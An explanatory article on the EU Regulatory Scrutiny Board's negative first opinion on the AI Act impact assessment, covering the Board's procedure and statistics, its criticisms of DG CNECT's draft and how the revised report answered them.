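# The EU Regulatory Scrutiny Board's negative first opinion on the AI Act impact assessment

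## What does a negative opinion from the Regulatory Scrutiny Board do to a Commission proposal?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It prohibits a few uses of AI and permits certain "high-risk" uses only if the system meets set requirements. In December 2020, the European Commission's own quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board (the Board), gave a negative opinion on the first draft of the law's impact assessment. The department in charge rewrote the assessment, the Board passed the new version in March 2021, and the Commission proposed the law in April. Both opinions appear in the Board's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for artificial intelligence* (2021), which the Commission published alongside the proposal.

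### The report and the people who judge it

The Commission is the EU's executive, and almost every EU law starts as a Commission proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, then amend the text and decide whether it becomes law. Within the Commission a single department, the lead department, prepares each proposal. For the AI Act this was DG CNECT, which handles digital policy. (DG is short for directorate-general, and in its opinions the Board calls the lead department simply "the DG".)

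When an initiative is likely to have significant economic, social or environmental effects, the lead department first writes an impact assessment. In it, the department describes the problem, considers whether the EU should act at all, and compares the expected costs and benefits of different courses of action, called policy options. It normally recommends one of them, the preferred option. The Commissioners can then see what they are choosing between. However, according to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Annual Report 2020*, some drafts that year concentrated on the option that politicians already favoured. Others left out key choices because the department wanted political guidance first, although an impact assessment is meant to inform that guidance.

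The Commission set up the Board in 2015 to catch such problems. In 2019 it had seven full-time posts, three of them for people outside the EU institutions, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)178* (2019). One outside member left in August 2020 and a new one started only in early 2021, so the Board was not at full strength when the AI Act impact assessment arrived. It now has nine posts, for a Director-General as chair, four senior officials and four outside experts, according to the European Commission's *What it does* page. Members serve for three years, which the Commission may extend by one year in exceptional circumstances, and have no other policy responsibilities.

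The Board judges the impact assessment report and, according to its *Annual Report 2022* (2023), "cannot and does not question the political objectives" of a proposal. In the AI file, it could ask DG CNECT to justify its choice of four practices to prohibit, but it was up to the Commissioners to decide whether the EU should prohibit any AI practice.

### From first draft to adoption

A department can ask for an "upstream" meeting, where Board members give informal advice early in the work. Later it submits a full draft report, normally four weeks before the Board meets, and every member reads all of it. Together they draw up a checklist of weaknesses, send it to the department three working days before the meeting, and invite a written reply. The meeting lasts about an hour, and the Board normally issues its opinion two days later.

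The Board then gives one of three verdicts. After a positive opinion, the department may go ahead, and the Board's comments are advisory. After a positive opinion with reservations, it may go ahead once it has fixed the weaknesses the Board names. A negative opinion means the draft falls short of the Commission's own better regulation guidelines, and the department must revise and resubmit it.

Whether a weak draft gets a negative opinion or one with reservations depends partly on whether the Regulatory Scrutiny Board trusts the department to fix it. The Board says a draft with significant weaknesses can still pass with reservations if the department answers the checklist convincingly and shows where it will make changes. DG CNECT sent additional information before the Board's meeting in December 2020 and promised changes. The Board acknowledged both but still gave a negative opinion.

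Once a report has passed, the lead department opens the interservice consultation, in which the other departments concerned comment on the draft law. The file then goes to the College of Commissioners, which usually decides by consensus under the working methods that the European Commission (2019) adopted at the start of Ursula von der Leyen's first term. Any member may ask for a vote, and a proposal then needs a majority of all members. The Commission publishes the impact assessment and every opinion on it only after adoption, so a negative opinion is officially an internal matter until then.

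The immediate effect of a negative opinion is delay. The department spends weeks rewriting the report, and the Board then usually has four weeks to judge the resubmitted version. In 2020 the Board took less than three weeks on average, and less than two when the planned adoption date was close. Even so, the Commission sometimes had to postpone adoption because the Board could not work faster.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board scores each version of a report, and in 2020 scores rose most between the first and second versions of reports it had rejected. Departments improved the descriptive parts most, such as the context and the definition of the problem, and found the analysis of impacts much harder to repair. The scores are weak evidence of how much better the reports became, because the Board assigns them itself and improvement after contact with the Board is one of its performance targets.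 The finding about impacts is perhaps more credible because it is less flattering to the Board.

### After a second refusal

If the Board also rejects the revised report, the lead department needs political approval to move the file forward. Under the 2020 rules, only the Vice-President for Interinstitutional Relations and Foresight, a Commissioner, could then approve the launch of the interservice consultation. The College would later decide whether to adopt the proposal, and could do so despite the Board's opinion. Anyone who wanted to proceed had to explain why.

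After two negative opinions, the Commission still went ahead with its proposal for a directive on corporate sustainability due diligence, which covers companies' responsibility for harm to people and the environment in their supply chains. A third attempt is also possible. In 2020 the Board twice rejected the report behind a proposal on pay transparency between men and women, then agreed "exceptionally" to look at a third version, which the department had thoroughly rewritten. The Board passed that version in January 2021.

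In a 2023 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, the European Commission stressed that the Board has no veto. An impact assessment informs the College of Commissioners but does not bind it, and the Board never reviews the draft law itself. The Board has no role once a proposal reaches Parliament and the Council, which can rewrite the text without any comparable check. In its 2026 communication on lawmaking, *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook*, the Commission complains that Parliament no longer assesses the impact of its own substantial amendments and that the Council never has. The final law may therefore differ considerably from the proposal whose impact assessment the Board reviewed.

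### How unusual was the verdict?

Not very. The Board's annual reports give these figures for draft impact assessments:

| Year | Drafts examined | Negative first opinions | Share | Negative second opinions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 60 | 25 | 42% | 2 |
| 2017 | 53 | 23 | 43% | 1 |
| 2018 | 76 | 21 | 28% | 1 |
| 2019 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 2020 | 41 | 19 | 46% | 1 |
| 2021 | 83 | 31 | 37% | 4 |
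| 2022 | 70 | 24 | 34% | 0 |

(The single case in 2019 reflects the change of Commission that year. When the Board finished its report for 2022, departments had not yet resubmitted all of that year's rejected drafts.)

The AI report was one of 19 drafts that received a negative first opinion in 2020, nearly half of all those the Board reviewed that year. The Board blamed haste, because the new Commission had committed itself to ambitious deadlines and some departments submitted drafts with key elements missing, which led "almost automatically" to a negative opinion. The most common faults in rejected reports that year included poor coherence with related initiatives, incomplete sets of options, options that differed in legal form but not in content, and thin analysis of competitiveness and small firms. All of these appear in the Board's opinion on the AI report, which suggests that DG CNECT's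 draft failed for fairly ordinary reasons.

The Board issued 120 first rejections between 2016 and 2021, but only nine second rejections. Most resubmitted reports pass, usually with reservations. Of the 15 reports that departments resubmitted in 2020, two received a positive opinion without reservations, twelve a positive opinion with reservations and one a second negative opinion. The AI report received a positive opinion without reservations on its second attempt, which was a better result than most rejected reports achieved.

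### Two other digital files

The Data Act, a law on access to data from connected products, followed the usual course. The digital-policy think tank Open Future reported the first verdict in *Regulatory Scrutiny Board issues a negative opinion* (2021), dated 27 October, well before the proposal came out, which shows that these opinions do not always stay confidential. The Board's complaints closely resembled those about the AI report. It found the purpose of the initiative and its relation to other laws unclear, the options vague, and the costs and benefits poorly presented. By 13 December, according to Open Future's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board issues a positive opinion with reservations* (2021), the Board had accepted a revised version. It saw substantial improvement in the problem definition and in the analysis of costs and benefits. It was still dissatisfied with the explanation of how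 the Data Act would fit with other laws, and with the conditions under which companies would have to share data with governments in emergencies.

The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission wants to use to expand computing capacity in Europe and reduce dependence on foreign cloud providers, had much more difficulty with the Board. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) contains all three verdicts. After its meeting on 14 January 2026, the Board gave a negative opinion, finding that the department had not established why European providers were losing ground, had not defined a "sovereign" service, and had presented benefit-to-cost ratios that were "not plausible". The department resubmitted the report on 25 February. The Board rejected it again, partly because the estimated benefits seemed to be driven by assumptions that the department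 itself acknowledged were arbitrary.

That second opinion ends with a reminder that the Board's verdict is "as a rule, final" and that the department could seek political guidance on whether to proceed. The department submitted a third version on 30 April, and the Board passed it, though it still wanted the totals to include the cost of moving users from one cloud service to another. The Board has thus agreed twice, over pay transparency and over cloud computing, to a third reading, which its rules treat as an exception. When the Commission badly wants a proposal, it can evidently prefer doing more work on the report to openly overriding the Board, since the public will eventually read the opinions.

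### Does the Board favour arguments about cost?

Some critics doubt that the Board can stay out of policy, even though it only checks reports. *The EU's Commission Regulatory Scrutiny Board* (2023), a study for the German campaign group LobbyControl and the Chamber of Labour in Vienna, argues that the Board puts economic costs first and that its second negative opinions have delayed laws on gender rights.

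The pay transparency report needed three attempts, so the delay is real, but the bias is harder to establish. In 2020 the Board's remarks on missing analysis most often concerned competitiveness and small firms, as LobbyControl would expect, but they also covered social effects such as income distribution and health. The Board also twice rejected the Cloud and AI Development Act, an industrial policy proposal, and there it worried that the department had exaggerated the benefits.

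These examples do not answer a subtler version of the complaint, which is that compliance costs are easy to express in euros and the protection of rights is not. In the summary table that the Board took from the revised AI report, the costs to businesses appear as sums of money, while every benefit is labelled "not quantifiable" or "not directly quantifiable". Even a reviewer who treats all impacts with the same care will find more to dispute on the cost side of such a table. Von der Leyen also made the Board's attention less even by strengthening its scrutiny of competitiveness when she added two members in December 2022.

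The Commission rejects the study's findings. The dispute reached the European Ombudsman in March 2023, when Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained about the Board's contacts with business and its lack of social and environmental expertise. The Commission replied that this misunderstands the Board's job, because members are recruited for their analytical skill and the departments are responsible for knowledge of each policy area. It also said that the Board had never met lobbyists about an individual file. The Ombudsman, who had opened an inquiry into the complaint, described the Board as having "a significant influence on the course and outcomes" of the Commission's decisions on legislative proposals. This description is more accurate than saying only that the Board has no veto, since a department cannot ignore a first negative opinion and needs a Vice-President's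 approval to go ahead after a second.

### The rules since April 2026

The Board cannot give a negative opinion on a proposal that has no impact assessment. In 2025 the Commission put forward a series of omnibus packages, single proposals that each amend several laws, under urgency procedures and without standard impact assessments. The series includes the Digital Omnibus on AI, which concerns the AI Act itself. As the legal scholar Alberto Alemanno recounts in *Deregulating Better Regulation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the Ombudsman ruled on three related cases in November 2025 and found that the Commission had not properly justified its claims of urgency, had consulted too narrowly and had skipped mandatory checks on consistency with climate goals. Alemanno reports that the Commission replied in February 2026, admitting failures of transparency but declining to withdraw or revise the proposals.

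The European Commission changed the rules on 28 April 2026, in its communication on a simpler rulebook. Major proposals, such as a new law on the scale of the AI Act, still need a full impact assessment and one of the Board's three verdicts, so they still risk a negative opinion. The rules are lighter for "targeted initiatives", which the Commission defines as changes that make an existing law work better without significantly altering its objectives. For these, the department writes a lighter assessment and the Board issues recommendations without a verdict. An amendment to the AI Act that the Commission classed as targeted would therefore not risk a negative opinion.

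Urgent proposals follow a separate procedure. The Commission will judge whether a matter is truly urgent by considering crises, legal deadlines, the consequences of waiting and, more contentiously, a "political context creating a need for urgent action". If an urgent proposal is likely to have significant effects, the department prepares an impact assessment "where feasible", and the Board again gives only recommendations. In the most extreme cases, the Commissioner responsible for better regulation may waive even these requirements. The Commission must then publish an analysis of the problem, the chosen approach and the key impacts within three months of adopting the proposal.

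The Commission argues that these changes extend scrutiny, because more proposals will come with an impact assessment and the Board will see files that previously bypassed it. It also promises to document every claim of urgency and every waiver in the proposal's explanatory memorandum. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, welcomed the direction in *Business supports the Commission's continued focus on better regulation* (2026) but wanted faster results. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, warned in *The Commission wants Better Regulation, but for whom?* (2026) that the Commission was entrenching political shortcuts. The Good Lobby (2026), a civil-society organisation that Alemanno founded, objected that officials could avoid the stricter procedure by presenting a reform as technical optimisation.

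Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. A light assessment with recommendations is an improvement on the omnibus packages of 2025, which went ahead without standard assessments, but a step down from the older commitment to assess every initiative with significant effects, including revisions. Which comparison matters more will depend on how the Commission sorts its proposals. Alemanno seems right to argue in Verfassungsblog that the Commission does this sorting itself and the Board has no say in whether a proposal is really urgent.

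The new approach took effect on the day of the communication, and the Commission is introducing it gradually until it has revised the better regulation guidelines and their accompanying toolbox. The Commission's web page on the Board still describes the older system, with three possible verdicts and a Vice-President's decision after two negative ones.

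## What did the Board find lacking in the draft?

DG CNECT submitted the draft on 18 November 2020, eight days after meeting the other Commission departments involved. The Board discussed it on 16 December and issued its opinion two days later, according to an annex that the European Commission attached to the final impact assessment. The opinion is little more than two pages long. In it, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board lists three "significant shortcomings":

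- The department had not made clear how the AI law would interact with other AI initiatives, in particular a planned initiative on liability.
- It had not discussed the precise content of the policy options or linked them closely enough to the problems. The set of options was incomplete, and the department had not explained why it discarded some.
- It had not clearly shown the relative costs for the kinds of AI that the law would regulate. Even with the planned relief measures, the Board could not tell whether fixed costs would keep SMEs out of the market.

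The Board then makes seven demands for improvement. The first is a general demand that DG CNECT complete and rework the content while streamlining the text around the most relevant information. This suggests that the draft was probably too long but lacked analysis on important points.

### Who deals with which problem?

The Board next wanted to know which problems the AI law would address and which it would leave to other laws. The Commission was planning general requirements for AI systems, new rules on liability (who pays when AI causes harm) and revisions to the safety laws for particular products, such as machinery. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021), the final version of the report, the AI law was due in the second quarter of 2021 and the liability rules between the end of 2021 and early 2022. The Commissioners would therefore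 have to decide on the AI law before seeing the liability rules.

The order matters because requirements and liability can partly replace each other. Requirements force a provider to take precautions before it sells a system, but the prospect of paying for harm afterwards also gives it a reason to take them. If liability already deters carelessness, requirements add less safety, and if requirements are expensive, it may be cheaper to rely more on liability. This is presumably why the Board asked whether the level of costs "affects the optimal balance with the liability framework".

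DG CNECT had a good argument for requirements. In the final report, the European Commission explains that opaque and complex AI systems make breaches of the law hard to detect and prove. Victims who cannot prove what went wrong will struggle to get compensation, which makes liability a weaker deterrent. But lawmakers could also address this problem by making proof easier in liability law. The Board did not say which solution it preferred, only that DG CNECT should justify its choice.

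Because the AI law overlapped with product safety law, a machine with an AI safety component might fall under both the AI law and the machinery rules. Its manufacturer would need to know how the two sets of requirements apply together.

### Options that differed mainly in legal form

The Board's most far-reaching criticism concerned the policy options. In July 2020 the Commission had published an inception impact assessment, an early outline for public comment. Agence Europe's *Commission publishes initial impact assessment on artificial intelligence* (2020) reported that it contained four options, ranging from the status quo to binding criteria for all AI applications. The options in the final report cover a similar range, including a voluntary label, separate rules for particular sectors, binding requirements for high-risk systems, and binding requirements for all AI.

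The Board complained that the draft's policy options dwelt on legal form at the expense of content. Two laws could both impose binding requirements on high-risk AI and still have little in common. One might ban facial recognition in public places, cover dozens of uses and require an outside inspection of each system, while the other might ban nothing, cover five uses and require only documentation. A Commissioner who preferred binding rules to a voluntary label would in effect have accepted the department's bans, high-risk list and obligations without seeing the alternatives. The Board wrote that "these are choices that policy makers need to be informed about".

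The department's preferred option prohibited four practices, and the Board asked for "a firm justification" of how the department had selected them. A ban is the most drastic measure in the law, so the draft needed to give a principle that covered these four practices and left out similar ones, and to show what else the department could have banned.

The Board's request for alternatives could have led to a stricter law as easily as to a looser one. Opinion was divided, for example, on remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. In the Commission's 2020 public consultation, 28% of online respondents wanted a general ban on it in public spaces, 29.2% wanted specific EU guidelines or legislation before anyone used it there, 15% would have allowed it in certain cases and under conditions, and 6.2% saw no need for further rules.

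The Board also wanted a clear definition of high-risk systems and evidence to support both the definition and the list. The Commission's White Paper on AI, a policy paper on which it had consulted, proposed that a system would be high-risk if it was used in a sector where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare or transport, and the particular use was also likely to create them. A hospital's appointment scheduler would normally fall outside this definition because a fault in it would seldom do serious harm.

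Only 449 of the 1,215 consultation participants answered the question on this definition, and 59% of those supported it. Of 408 stakeholders who sent position papers, 74 called the definition unclear or in need of improvement. Some found it too broad and others too narrow. In at least six papers, stakeholders favoured the five levels of risk proposed by the German Data Ethics Commission, and in at least five they suggested matrices combining the severity of possible harm with the degree of human control. DG CNECT therefore already had several alternatives when it wrote the draft that the Board considered incomplete.

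The department also needed to trace each obligation back to a problem, because only then could it judge whether the obligation was worth its cost or whether a lighter version might work just as well. Records, for example, help an inspector reconstruct what an opaque system did, but they do little by themselves to correct biased training data. More than 80% of online respondents supported each of the requirements in the White Paper, including human oversight, good training data and record-keeping, but that support didn't establish whether the requirements were worth their cost.

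### Can officials reliably identify high-risk systems?

The Board asked how anyone could reliably identify high risks given AI's complexity, continuous adaptation and unpredictability. These were among the unusual characteristics that DG CNECT called "problem drivers" and that formed part of its argument for new rules. In the final report, the European Commission explains complexity as the many interlinked components and processes of an AI system. The other two terms refer to the ability of some systems to keep learning while they operate, sometimes with unforeseen results.

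If officials leave a system off the list because of how it behaves at launch, their judgement may soon be out of date, since a system that keeps learning may change its behaviour. Officials can partly avoid this by judging the system by its purpose rather than by how it works. Software that ranks job applicants can damage people's careers whichever algorithm it uses, so a change of algorithm need not affect its place on the list.

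The White Paper's definition already tended to classify systems by use, which makes the Board's question less damaging. The question also applies to only some AI. According to the final report, most systems at the time followed rules that programmers had written, and only some could adapt during use. However, a system's use is a better guide to how much harm a mistake could do than to how likely a mistake is. Officials who classify by use will also miss uses that nobody has thought of yet.

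New uses are a good reason to let officials change the list, but the Board doubted that a changing list was compatible with legal certainty, one of the initiative's own objectives. A firm might spend two years developing a product that is not on the list, and officials might then add it shortly before launch. The firm would face requirements and a conformity assessment it had not budgeted for. This possibility alone might put off investors. A fixed list would remove the risk but would gradually become outdated.

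A few consultation respondents had also warned that reviewing high-risk sectors too often could reduce legal certainty. The Board asked DG CNECT to explain how the list could change while preserving it. Legal certainty depends largely on who may amend the list, what evidence they need, and how much notice firms receive.

### Costs, small firms and development abroad

The word "relative" matters in the Board's phrase "relative costs", because Commissioners can do little with a sum in euros unless they can compare it with the cost of developing a system or with a firm's sales. For example, a hypothetical fixed cost of €20,000 is 0.2% of sales for a firm that sells €10 million a year, but 10% for one that sells €200,000. If only large firms can absorb such costs, the law will change which firms are in the market as well as how they behave. The Board therefore asked about the effects of high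 costs on "market development and composition".

In the final report, the European Commission uses similar reasoning to argue for an EU law. It says large companies can spread the cost of coping with different national rules over larger sales, while small ones may stay out of other countries' markets. The argument is fair, but it also applies to the fixed costs of the EU law itself. A small firm that sells in several member states might save more from common rules than it spends on compliance, but one that sells only at home would have less to gain.

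The Board complained that it could not tell how high compliance costs would be. It asked DG CNECT to analyse "the effects of high costs", so it clearly thought high costs possible, but it did not predict them. In a paper on the impact assessment, the member of the European Parliament Axel Voss (2022) therefore overstates the opinion when he writes that the Board first rejected the AI Act "as it predicted high compliance costs". Costs were also only one of the Board's three reasons for the negative opinion.

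The Board also wanted more detail on the costs to public authorities, including the cost of keeping the list of high-risk products up to date. It asked about the risk that developers would create certain high-risk applications outside Europe. Strict rules could have this effect even if foreign providers had to meet them to sell in the EU, because a developer might prefer to start in a market with fewer requirements and consider Europe later. Europe could then lose expertise and investment, and European users might wait longer for useful products.

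The Board suggested testing the department's assumptions by looking at the United States, China and South Korea, with attention to legal certainty, trust, uptake, data availability and liability. The Commission's reasoning about trust was particularly weak. The department argued that rules would increase trust, which would encourage people and firms to use AI. The final report cites a survey in which 65% of European companies called a lack of trust among citizens an obstacle to adopting AI. This is evidence that distrust hinders adoption, but not that regulation would reduce distrust.

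Experience abroad might have helped a little. The European Ombudsman describes the AI Act as the world's first comprehensive legal framework on AI, so no country had already tried the same thing. But DG CNECT could have checked whether uptake rose after governments introduced narrower rules.

### Testing, consultation and indicators of success

DG CNECT was counting on regulatory sandboxes to reduce the burden on small firms. The Board asked it to explain what "reliable testing" means for AI and what the limits of experimenting are. Testing one conventional machine usually shows how others of the same design will behave, but an AI system that keeps learning may behave differently after it leaves the sandbox, so a good test result may not stay valid for long. If a firm has to repeat the tests, it saves less money.

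There was also some doubt about whether a sandbox would save a small firm money by exempting it from certain rules or only by giving it advice from the regulator. The department later had to clarify that it did not intend any exemptions, which suggests that the draft was unclear on this point.

The Board also found the use of the public consultation unbalanced. It wanted the department to better reflect the views of different groups, including SMEs and relevant minorities. The European Commission's annex helps explain why, as it records 53 position papers from large companies and only 21 from SMEs. Business associations sent another 60 and may have represented some small firms too. SMEs also took a position on the proposed requirements less often than large companies did. Simply reporting the most common business view would therefore give large companies more weight.

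Headline percentages could also make the most popular answer look like a majority view. Asked how to deal with concerns about AI, 42% of respondents chose a new regulatory framework, a third preferred to adapt existing legislation, 3% thought current law sufficient, and most of the others had a different opinion. DG CNECT could fairly report that a new law was the most popular answer, but not that most respondents supported it. Since participants chose to take part, the figures are also a poor measure of public opinion. Respondents' arguments are more useful for an impact assessment, and they can be good even if only a minority makes them.

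Finally, the Board asked the department to make clear "what success would look like" and to specify indicators for monitoring and evaluation. This is a standard request, but harder to meet for a law that aims both to prevent harm and to encourage the use of AI. If more people use AI, the number of incidents may rise even if each system becomes safer. Reported incidents may also rise simply because the law requires providers to report them. The department therefore needed to decide in advance which numbers would count as success, and preferably to measure them before the law took effect.

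### What the Board did not say

The Board does not dispute in its opinion that AI creates problems or that the EU should act on them. It takes the department's list of problems as given and criticises the options for not being linked closely enough to it. It also does not object to the legal basis or ask why the member states could not act alone. The Board does sometimes question the problem itself in other opinions, as it did with the Cloud and AI Development Act. Its silence here is not an endorsement, especially since it does not judge policy, but the opinion is not evidence that the AI Act was unnecessary.

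Under EU law, a measure must not go further than necessary to achieve its aim. To judge whether the proposal met this test, the Commissioners had to know what it would cost and whether a milder measure would work. The Board found the draft inadequate on both points. It did not call the proposal disproportionate, and a better report might have shown that the preferred option was proportionate or that it was not.

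More surprisingly, the Board did not ask how often AI systems cause harm, or how much of that harm the requirements would prevent. Without some idea of these benefits, nobody can judge whether the costs are excessive. The omission gives some support to critics who think the Board pays more attention to costs than to protection, although its questions about the prohibited practices and liability were at least as much about protection as about costs.

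### Reading the opinion without the draft

The European Commission does not seem to have released the draft that the Board reviewed. Its publication page, *Impact Assessment of the Regulation on Artificial intelligence* (2021), has only the final report, its annexes and a summary. In another case, the Commission refused access to a draft impact assessment on food information for consumers and to the Board's opinion on it, and the European Ombudsman (2024) found maladministration. In a separate dispute over later documents on the AI Act, the Commission eventually granted wider access because of "the passage of time". A request for the 2020 draft might therefore have a better chance now than in 2021.

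The Board does not name the four practices it had in mind, so they cannot be identified without the draft. The published proposal also contained four prohibitions, according to *Prohibited practices under the draft AI Act* by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Two were on the manipulation of behaviour, one was on social scoring, and one was on the real-time use of remote biometric identification by law enforcement in public places.

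These may not have been the same four, because the list could easily have changed between November and April. It was still changing shortly before adoption. On 13 April 2021, eight days before the Commission published the proposal, Bloomberg's *EU Poised to Set AI Rules That Would Ban Surveillance, Scoring* (2021) described a leaked version that would have banned AI systems used for mass surveillance. That version required prior authorisation for remote biometric identification, according to *Draft EU AI Regulation Would Ban Social Scoring, Limit 'High-Risk' Uses* (2021) by EPIC, an American privacy organisation.

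In the annex to the final report, the European Commission describes several elements as new, including a table of the content of all the options, a table of discarded alternatives, an annex that justifies each high-risk use and an overview of developments in other countries. The draft presumably lacked these, which fits the Board's complaints. But DG CNECT wrote this account to show that it had responded, and words such as "reworked" and "clarified" don't show how bad the original passages were. Some of the seemingly missing content may have been in the draft in a less prominent or less readable form.

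The design of the law may have changed too. The Board refers to public authorities "tasked to establish evolving lists of risk rated AI products", whereas the final report gives the Commission the power to amend the list, within limits set by the legislator. Perhaps the draft gave this task to other authorities, or perhaps the Board was describing it loosely. The draft's cost figures are also unknown, so outsiders cannot check whether the Board was right to find them inadequate. The published opinion omits further technical comments that the Board sent directly to DG CNECT.

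## What changed before the Board gave a positive second opinion?

DG CNECT spent between nine and ten weeks revising the rejected report. Representatives of the other departments met again on 18 January 2021. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board records the revised version as submitted on 23 February, though DG CNECT gives the date as 22 February in its chronology. This time the Board decided by written procedure, without a meeting.

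| Date | Event | Days since previous event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 November 2020 | DG CNECT submits the first draft | |
| 16 December 2020 | The Board discusses it | 28 |
| 18 December 2020 | Negative opinion | 2 |
| 23 February 2021 | DG CNECT resubmits the report | 67 |
| 22 March 2021 | Positive opinion (cover date) | 27 |
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission adopts the proposal | 30 |

The whole process took 154 days. The second opinion itself is undated, so the Board may have finished it slightly before the date on the cover.

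### Did the opinion delay the AI Act?

The proposal was delayed twice, and the Board had nothing to do with the first delay. The European Commission's *Annex I* to its work programme for 2020 scheduled the AI legislation for the last quarter of that year. On 27 May 2020, almost six months before the Board received the draft, the European Commission's *Adjusted Commission Work Programme 2020* (2020) moved it to the first quarter of 2021, as part of wider changes made because of the pandemic. The European Commission's *Commission Work Programme 2021* (2020), published in October, still scheduled the legislation for 2021.

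The Commission then missed its end-of-March deadline by three weeks, most likely because of the negative opinion. The positive opinion came 94 days after the negative one, and the Commission adopted the proposal 30 days later. Had the first opinion, on 18 December, been positive, the Commission could have taken twice as long and still adopted the proposal by mid-February. By the time DG CNECT resubmitted the report, the deadline was almost impossible to meet. The Board's usual four weeks would run until 23 March, leaving eight days for the interservice consultation and all other remaining steps.

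This evidence is circumstantial, however. DG CNECT would also have had to revise the report after a positive opinion with reservations. The leaked version showed that the Commission was still changing the list of prohibited practices in April, so disagreements about the law itself may have taken up time. The opinion probably contributed to the delay, but it added at most about three weeks to the schedule then in force, compared with the three years Parliament and the Council later spent on the law.

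### The five options

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) presents these options:

- **Option 1:** an EU law that creates a voluntary label for AI systems.
- **Option 2:** separate measures for particular sectors and uses.
- **Option 3:** a single law with binding requirements for high-risk AI in all sectors.
- **Option 3+:** the same law, plus voluntary codes of conduct for other AI.
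- **Option 4:** a single law with binding requirements for all AI, whatever the risk.

DG CNECT preferred Option 3+ because it offered proportionate safeguards while limiting costs "to a minimum". A voluntary label would impose no compulsory costs, so this can't be literally true. The argument must be that Option 3+ is the cheapest way to achieve enough protection, which depends on how much protection each option would bring.

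In the final report, DG CNECT describes each option in far more detail than the Board had found in the draft. It introduces five requirements under Option 1, which only firms that want the label would have to meet. They cover training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. DG CNECT links each requirement to a feature of AI that causes problems, such as opacity or dependence on data. Under Option 2, it sets out the prohibited practices and the measures each sector would need, and under Option 3, the method for deciding which systems are high-risk.

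The options still did not get equal treatment. Judging by its table of contents, the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) describes Option 3 in about 13 pages and Option 4 in less than one. This is partly excusable because Option 4 would mostly apply Option 3's requirements to more systems. But a Commissioner who wanted to regulate all AI would have had little material to use.

DG CNECT's account of its revisions mentions no change to the preferred option. It describes Option 3+ as "reworked", which implies that the option was already in the draft. As far as the published documents show, the Board's opinion therefore led DG CNECT to explain the policy better but not to change it.

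### Alternatives within the options

DG CNECT also added the alternatives the Board had requested for what to prohibit, what to class as high-risk and what to require of providers.

On prohibited practices, the revised impact assessment considered a complete ban on remote biometric identification and other bans that civil-society organisations had requested. Under Option 2, it also described a separate measure to restrict biometric identification in public places. The examples in its reply to the Board are all stricter than the preferred option. The Board had asked for alternatives in general, but the report would have been less useful to anyone who thought four bans were too many.

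DG CNECT did more to justify the high-risk list. It distinguished AI that serves as a safety component of a product, such as a machine, from stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. For safety components, the classification follows existing product safety law, and an annex names those laws. For stand-alone systems, DG CNECT started from 132 use cases collected by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), added other possible applications, and assessed them all by the severity and likelihood of harm. The annex that justifies each use on the resulting list clearly answers the Board and allows critics to dispute individual entries. The method's weak point is that a use missing from the initial pool could not reach the list.

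One alternative would have made providers responsible for assessing the risk of their own systems. This might catch new uses sooner than an official list would, because a provider knows what it is building. But providers would have a conflict of interest, and two firms with similar products might reach different conclusions. DG CNECT rejected the idea. It also rejected the European Parliament's proposal for binding requirements on accessibility and on social and environmental well-being, and left these to the voluntary codes.

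DG CNECT discarded these alternatives in the chapter that describes the options, before the chapter that estimates their impacts. The Commissioners could therefore see why it had rejected a complete ban on biometric identification, but they had much less information about what such a ban would cost or how much harm it would prevent.

### How well did DG CNECT answer the Board?

In an annex to the final report, DG CNECT replies to each of the Board's comments. Comparing these replies with the Board's demands and with the report gives the following result:

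| The Board's demand | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Complete and streamline the report | Partly met |
| Explain the relationship with product safety law | Met |
| Justify the division of labour with liability law | Partly met |
| Consider whether high costs affect that division | Not answered in the reply |
| Describe the content of the options | Met |
| Justify the prohibited practices and give alternatives | Partly met |
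| Define and justify the high-risk list | Met |
| Justify the obligations | Met |
| Explain how to identify high risks reliably | Partly met |
| Reconcile a changing list with legal certainty | Met |
| Clarify fixed costs and effects on SMEs | Partly met |
| Assess whether development will move abroad | Only acknowledged |
| Learn from other countries | Partly met |
| Explain testing and sandboxes | Partly met |
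| Reflect the views of different stakeholders | Partly met |
| Define success and choose indicators | Partly met |

The demand to streamline the report conflicted with most of the Board's other demands. DG CNECT says it concentrated on the key information, but it also added tables, annexes and alternatives, and the main text alone is about 90 pages long.

DG CNECT dealt well with the changing list of high-risk systems. Before each change, the Commission would need evidence, expert advice, a broad consultation and a new impact assessment. Firms would then get a "sufficient" transitional period, and although DG CNECT did not say how long it would be, they would know a change was coming well before they had to comply.

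The answer on how to identify high risks is less convincing. DG CNECT argued that judging the severity and likelihood of harm is an appropriate method even for complex and unpredictable systems. Severity is often clear from a system's purpose, but unpredictability makes likelihood hard to estimate, so naming likelihood as a criterion doesn't answer the Board's question.

On competitiveness, the Board had asked whether developers would create some high-risk applications outside Europe. DG CNECT replied that it had ruled out such applications being available only outside Europe. This did not answer the Board's question, because a firm can develop a product abroad and still sell it in the EU.

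The new annex on other countries has a similar gap. The Board had asked what those countries' experience showed about trust, uptake, data and liability. The annex instead lists their "ethical and accountability frameworks", which is useful background but doesn't show whether the rules worked.

DG CNECT explained that SMEs in a regulatory sandbox would save on specialist legal and procedural advice and reach the market faster. This partly addresses the Board's concern about systems that change after testing, because legal advice remains useful even if the test results no longer apply. Much of the promised relief would then come from the regulator's help rather than the testing, so it would depend on how much staff time authorities can give each firm.

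The revised impact assessment reports stakeholders' views better, giving separate figures for different groups on questions such as costs, biometric identification and the need for regulation. But in the summary, which busy readers are most likely to see, the European Commission writes simply that industry agrees with limiting binding requirements to high-risk applications. Only 54.6% of business respondents to the public consultation took that view.

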